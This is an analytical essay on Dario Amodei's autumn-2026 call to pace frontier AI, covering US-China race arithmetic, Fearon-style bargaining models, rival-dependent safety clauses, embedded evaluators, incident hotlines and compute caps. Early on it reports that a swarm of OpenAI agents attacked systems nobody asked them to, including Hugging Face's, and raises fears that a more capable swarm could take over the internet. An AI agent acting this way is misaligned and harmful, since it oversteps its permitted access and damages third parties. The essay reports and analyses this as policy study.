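On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. That week, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

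Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

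Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China, and on 14 September he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". The same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the argument as fear-mongering.

### What Amodei asked for

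Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check safety promises, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could verify compliance.

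The first step lets outsiders confirm that a company is keeping its promises but does not slow development, so when Altman matched it, he committed OpenAI to less than his words of agreement suggested. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law may forbid rivals to coordinate. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, add that the industry has not agreed on what a slower pace means. It could mean a limit on what models can do, on computing power, or on the share of resources a company spends on new models.

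Amodei also limited how far the democracies should slow down. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, he argued that they could slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects might pull ahead. Some arithmetic shows what this rule allows. Suppose the American lead is *L* months at today's speed, and that the United States slows to a fraction *r* of that speed while China continues at a fraction *k*:

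months until the lead is gone = *L* ÷ (*k* − *r*)

American delay gained by then = (1 − *r*) × months until the lead is gone

| American lead | American speed | Chinese speed | Lead gone after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 75% | 100% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
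| 6 months | 50% | 50% | Never | No limit |

If China keeps its present speed, the total delay equals the United States' lead, however gradually the lead is used up. If something slows China by a quarter, the same lead allows twice the delay. This gives Amodei a reason to combine a slowdown with chip controls, a combination that otherwise looks contradictory. But he probably had other reasons too, since Seth reported that Anthropic had been urging tighter controls since at least July, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown.

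Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Most outside estimates put the American lead at three to eight months, and Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). By any of these estimates, the lead alone would not provide the extra time Amodei wanted.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a slowdown needs to last many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he concludes that a safe slowdown probably requires a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

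Others think the rule exaggerates the drawbacks of a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. In the formula, *k* would then fall along with *r*. *America First*, a blog post, also questions the premise that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Both arguments are strong if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, but the evidence for that dependence is still disputed.

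In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) prefers to measure the American advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He expects computing power to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. By his ratio, a single Chinese project would match the average American developer only if at least nine American companies split US compute equally. Pooling would be a more serious threat if the ratio fell to three to one, as it does by 2030 in the Rhodium Group's most favourable case for China. Three equal American companies would then each have only as much compute as the Chinese project.

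### Why Beijing saw a targeted constraint

In his essay, Amodei also urged the American government not to let China buy advanced AI chips or chipmaking machinery, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's cooperation.

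The complaint is correct about the chip controls. They are a targeted constraint, and a Chinese official needs no psychological bias to expect them to hurt China. The slowdown is harder to classify. If both countries halved their speed, the gap in capability would stay the same, so the slowdown would be a common constraint in its effect. But it would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that makes second place permanent. He therefore wants the United States to be prepared to use threats to bring about a mutual deal.

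Chinese commentators went further and suspected that nobody would slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed to Anthropic's huge contracts for computing power and its plans to go public, which the press had reported the day before Amodei's essay.

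The contracts are ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic could slow its research and still need the compute to serve customers. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But one company's pause after an incident is little evidence of what the industry would do without an incident.

The American critic Dave Karpf made a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A limit that preserves the current ranking benefits the leading company. This explains Musk's support less well, since he had admitted that xAI's models trailed. But a trailing company may also welcome a pause, and agreeing on social media required no sacrifice from him.

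The commerce ministry was less accurate in treating an executive's essay as evidence of American policy, since the American president was publicly attacking the essay. Ma answered that officials and companies differ only in method and share the aim of staying ahead of China. Amodei and Bessent do share that aim, and Amodei endorsed Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead. But Ma overlooks that only one of them was offering to negotiate a common limit.

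Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. His reply therefore does not show how China would respond to a proposal for a common limit that did not also target China. Pachocki's essay would have been a better test, because it calls for international coordination without mentioning China, chip controls or an American lead. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see signs of serious danger in their own models.

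### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump received President Xi Jinping for a state visit later in September. Before the visit, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to use their planned dialogue on AI to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The visit produced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouragement for further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

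A hotline may have been easier to accept because it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or how much computing power it uses. Neither government had to decide whether it would lose more than the other, a judgment that the shared-circumstance effect distorts.

*How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) reports that Trump travelled to China on 18 November. The two leaders' public positions on international rules for AI stayed far apart. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still mentioned only one specific measure with China, the hotline. He again wanted Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

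Amodei's proposals for domestic law had become more detailed, and included outside testing and audits as well as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The White House's position had also changed somewhat. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators.

### When two sides' claims cannot both be met

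Historians and political scientists have studied a similar problem in the origins of wars. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars tend to begin when countries disagree about their relative strength and each expects to do well, which scholars call mutual optimism. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is costly, two countries should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result, and asked why they sometimes fail to find one.

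Suppose two countries dispute something they can divide, such as territory. Each will accept any share at least as large as its estimated chance of winning a fight, minus the losses it expects from fighting. A settlement is possible if these minimum shares add up to no more than 100%.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Expected cost to each side | Least each will accept | Total | Settlement possible? |
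|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60% | 120% | No |
| 60% | 15 points | 45% | 90% | Yes |
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 80% | Yes |

Two rivals who each expect to win can therefore still reach an agreement if they both think the contest will be damaging enough. In AI, the dangers include losing control of the technology, which could harm both countries. Warnings such as Pachocki's could make an agreement possible without changing anyone's view of who is ahead, but only if both governments believe them.

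Pessimists should find it easier to agree, since two sides that each expect a 40% chance of winning leave 20% to share in a deal. But fear of losing may also make them hurry. Fearon stressed that countries may reject a mutually beneficial deal because they cannot trust each other to keep it. A government that expects to fall behind may think it has to act before its rival's advantage becomes permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

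The shared-circumstance effect could also hinder an agreement by making each side think that a common limit would lower its own chance of winning. Suppose a limit cuts the risk of disaster from 30% to 10%, and each of two countries has a 50% chance of winning if there is no disaster, with or without the limit. If both governments care only about winning without a disaster, each has a 35% chance (50% × 70%) without the limit and a 45% chance (50% × 90%) with it, so both should accept. But if each believes the limit would cut its own 50% chance to 35%, it expects only about a 32% chance (35% × 90%) of winning without a disaster, and refuses. In this example, a government will turn down a limit that would benefit it if it expects the limit to cut its 50% chance below about 39%.

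### Which pattern the statements fit

The statements of autumn 2026 fit neither pattern neatly.

| Speaker | Position on slowing down | View of relative position |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | China would not pause, so the United States can't | America must prevent China from pulling ahead |
| Trump | It would give China an advantage | America leads but could lose its lead |
| Amodei | Democracies should slow by no more than their lead | America leads, and a Chinese lead would be dangerous |
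| Ma | American companies want others to slow down | America leads but is finding it harder to stay ahead |

The American and Chinese speakers in the table broadly agree that America leads and could lose that lead. Their beliefs are compatible, and they may all be correct. If both sides were optimists, Americans would instead claim a secure lead and the Chinese would claim that they were about to take it, and if both were pessimists, each would say that it was losing.

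The American and Chinese governments can fail to reach a deal even when they agree on their chances of winning. Suppose both put the American chance at 60% today and expect it to be 50% in a year. The United States would like to sign now, on terms that reflect its 60% chance. China would do better to wait. Even if China signed now, the United States would worry that it would demand better terms a year later. This is close to what Fearon called a commitment problem, and it requires no misjudgment on either side.

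The argument depends on the gap closing. If Parrack is right that compute will matter more as AI improves, the American position should strengthen, and China, rather than the United States, would have reason to settle early. The two governments would then need to agree on how to measure their positions before they could agree on a division. If Americans measured the gap in months and the Chinese measured it in chips, each side could conclude that its own position was weakening, which would encourage both to settle but might also encourage them to rush.

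Bessent's remark comes closest to the pattern in which fear of losing encourages haste. But he was describing a pause that China would ignore. If he is right about China, the pause would burden only the United States, and his fear is reasonable. To find out whether the shared-circumstance effect influenced him, someone would have to ask whether he would still oppose a pause that China verifiably observed. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) treats reciprocal Chinese restraint as the condition for an American slowdown, so at least some Americans who worry about China distinguish between the two cases.

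Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. This is the opposite of the shared-circumstance effect, because he expects a limit on everyone to leave his own position unchanged. He also has an interest in making this claim, since he heads a leading company.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Amodei's rule ties the length of a slowdown to an estimate of the lead, so an error in the estimate makes the slowdown too short or too long. If the United States is eight months ahead but believes it is three, it gives up five months of safety work that it had time for. If it mistakes a three-month lead for an eight-month one, it may slow down until China is five months ahead. The published estimates for 2026 differ by about that much.

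Companies' safety policies have also depended on what rivals do. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

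Such clauses are reasonable because, as Leicht warns, almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to slow down, so a careful company's sacrifice might achieve little. But a mistaken belief could trigger some of these clauses more easily than others. A company can test a model that a rival has released. To judge whether a rival is about to reach some level of capability, it has to forecast unreleased work, which is what developers know least about. An alarmed company could sincerely conclude that this condition was met when it was not.

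OpenAI's clause had stricter conditions. The company had to confirm rigorously that the rival had already developed or released such a system, announce any change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition matters because a company that weakens its safeguards over a mistaken belief about a rival can become the kind of rival that other companies feared.

Suppose two developers, A and B, both have safeguards at 80 out of 100. A wrongly believes that B has dropped to 40 and lowers its own to 50. B correctly sees that A's safeguards are now weaker and may lower its own to 60. If each has promised to keep its safeguards above the other's, A must raise its own above 60 once it discovers its mistake, but without that promise nothing would reverse the decline.

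A company's belief about its position can make it less careful even if no clause in its policy mentions rivals. Amodei wrote in November that a careful company is better able to raise other companies' standards when it leads, although being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that holds this view and wrongly thinks it has fallen to second place has a principled reason to hurry, as well as a commercial one. Pachocki proposes turning the companies' policies into widely mandated standards. If everyone had to meet the same standard, a developer would have less need to guess what rivals were doing before deciding how careful to be.

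### Measuring capabilities and reporting incidents

One of the main sources of misjudgment is that developers compare their own unreleased models with their rivals' released ones. Embedded evaluators with access to several laboratories could correct this by testing the laboratories' internal models in the same way on the same date. Governments could then estimate how far one developer's internal models are ahead of another's, which public tests cannot measure.

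But the proposal covers only companies that agree to take part. If American developers let evaluators publish their findings and Chinese developers do not, China will learn more about American models than Americans learn about Chinese ones. An American official who knew the details of a domestic setback might therefore underestimate a similar one in China, much as Moore and Small's volunteers underestimated how badly others had done on a hard quiz.

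Shared incident reports address this more directly, because they show each side the other's difficulties. In the throwing game, students learned fastest when they could watch an awkward object go astray for both players. A Chinese official who knows about the Hugging Face attack can infer that American developers struggle to control their agents. If the hotline carried reports of similar trouble in China, an American official could infer the same about Chinese developers, and both officials would have evidence that their countries share the problem.

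The reports would be misleading if one country disclosed much more than the other, as happened with failed launches during the missile gap. If one country reports ten incidents and its rival reports one, the first may be more accident-prone or may just be more honest. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on which kinds of incident they must report and by letting evaluators check a sample of each company's records.

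### Limits on computing power

Governments could check a limit on computing power partly from outside, since large data centres are visible from space. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Checking a limit on research would therefore require inspectors, or technical tools that report how a developer uses its chips. In an open letter, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed it. Singer considers verification tools essential, but says that the science behind them is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

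Negotiators would also have to choose the form of the limit, which determines who gains. The table starts from Parrack's ratio of nine to one.

| Rule applied to both countries | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9 units | 1 unit | 9 times |
| Each cuts its compute by half | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 times |
| Neither may use more than 3 units | 3 | 1 | 3 times |
| Neither may use more than 1 unit | 1 | 1 | None |

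All three limits have the same wording for both countries, but only the first keeps the ratio unchanged. Each government could still call that one unfair. An American official could point out that the United States gives up nine times as much compute as China, and a Chinese official could point out that China stays just as far behind. Under the caps, only the United States gives anything up, so its objection would not be a sign of bias. A government's complaints are less credible if it objects equally to every form of the limit.

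### Forecasting the rival's losses

Before negotiating over a proposed limit, each government could have one team estimate how many months of progress its own country would lose and a separate team estimate how many the rival would lose. Officials would compare the two estimates before deciding whether the limit would handicap their own country. In the trivia game, students neglected their opponent much less when they were asked about the opponent's chances instead of their own.

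If the governments shared their forecasts, a mediator could apply a stronger check by comparing them. For example, the United States might forecast that the limit would shrink its lead by four months, while China forecast that it would widen that lead by three. At least one forecast would be wrong, and the mediator could ask each government which assumption produced the difference. They might disagree about cheating, or about how efficiently Chinese developers use their chips, and inspectors could investigate either.

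Governments would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses in forecasts they planned to share, since the side that appears to lose more can demand compensation. Private forecasts are therefore likely to be more honest. They also require few resources, and a government can make them without its rival's consent. But they are unlikely to eliminate the bias, since neither warning people about it nor making them estimate their rivals' scores removed the error in the experiments.

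### When better information makes the race worse

Several of these remedies are based on the assumption that developers are more careful when they have a more accurate picture of their rivals. In the race models, however, knowing rivals' capabilities makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

The effect of the information depends on what it shows. Satellite photographs calmed the fear of a missile gap because they showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. If evaluators found that the American lead in internal models was one month, rather than the six officials had believed, the slowdown permitted under Amodei's rule would shrink to a month, and American developers would have a new reason to hurry. The discovery could also help an agreement by showing Washington that relying on its lead alone was too risky. Nobody can know in advance which reaction would prevail.

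Evaluators can avoid some of this danger by reporting whether a developer has kept its promises without publishing how capable its models are. Rivals need to know that the others are complying, but not always who is ahead. A slowdown could then last as long as evaluators could verify that each side was taking part, whatever the size of the lead.

A slowdown agreement could work even if inspectors did not detect cheating immediately. If both countries run at half speed and China secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month on the United States for every month that passes unnoticed. If the United States started with a three-month lead, it would still be ahead after five months of undetected cheating. China has no such lead, and if the United States cheated for five months, China would fall another two and a half months behind, measured at today's speed. China therefore has at least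 as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.
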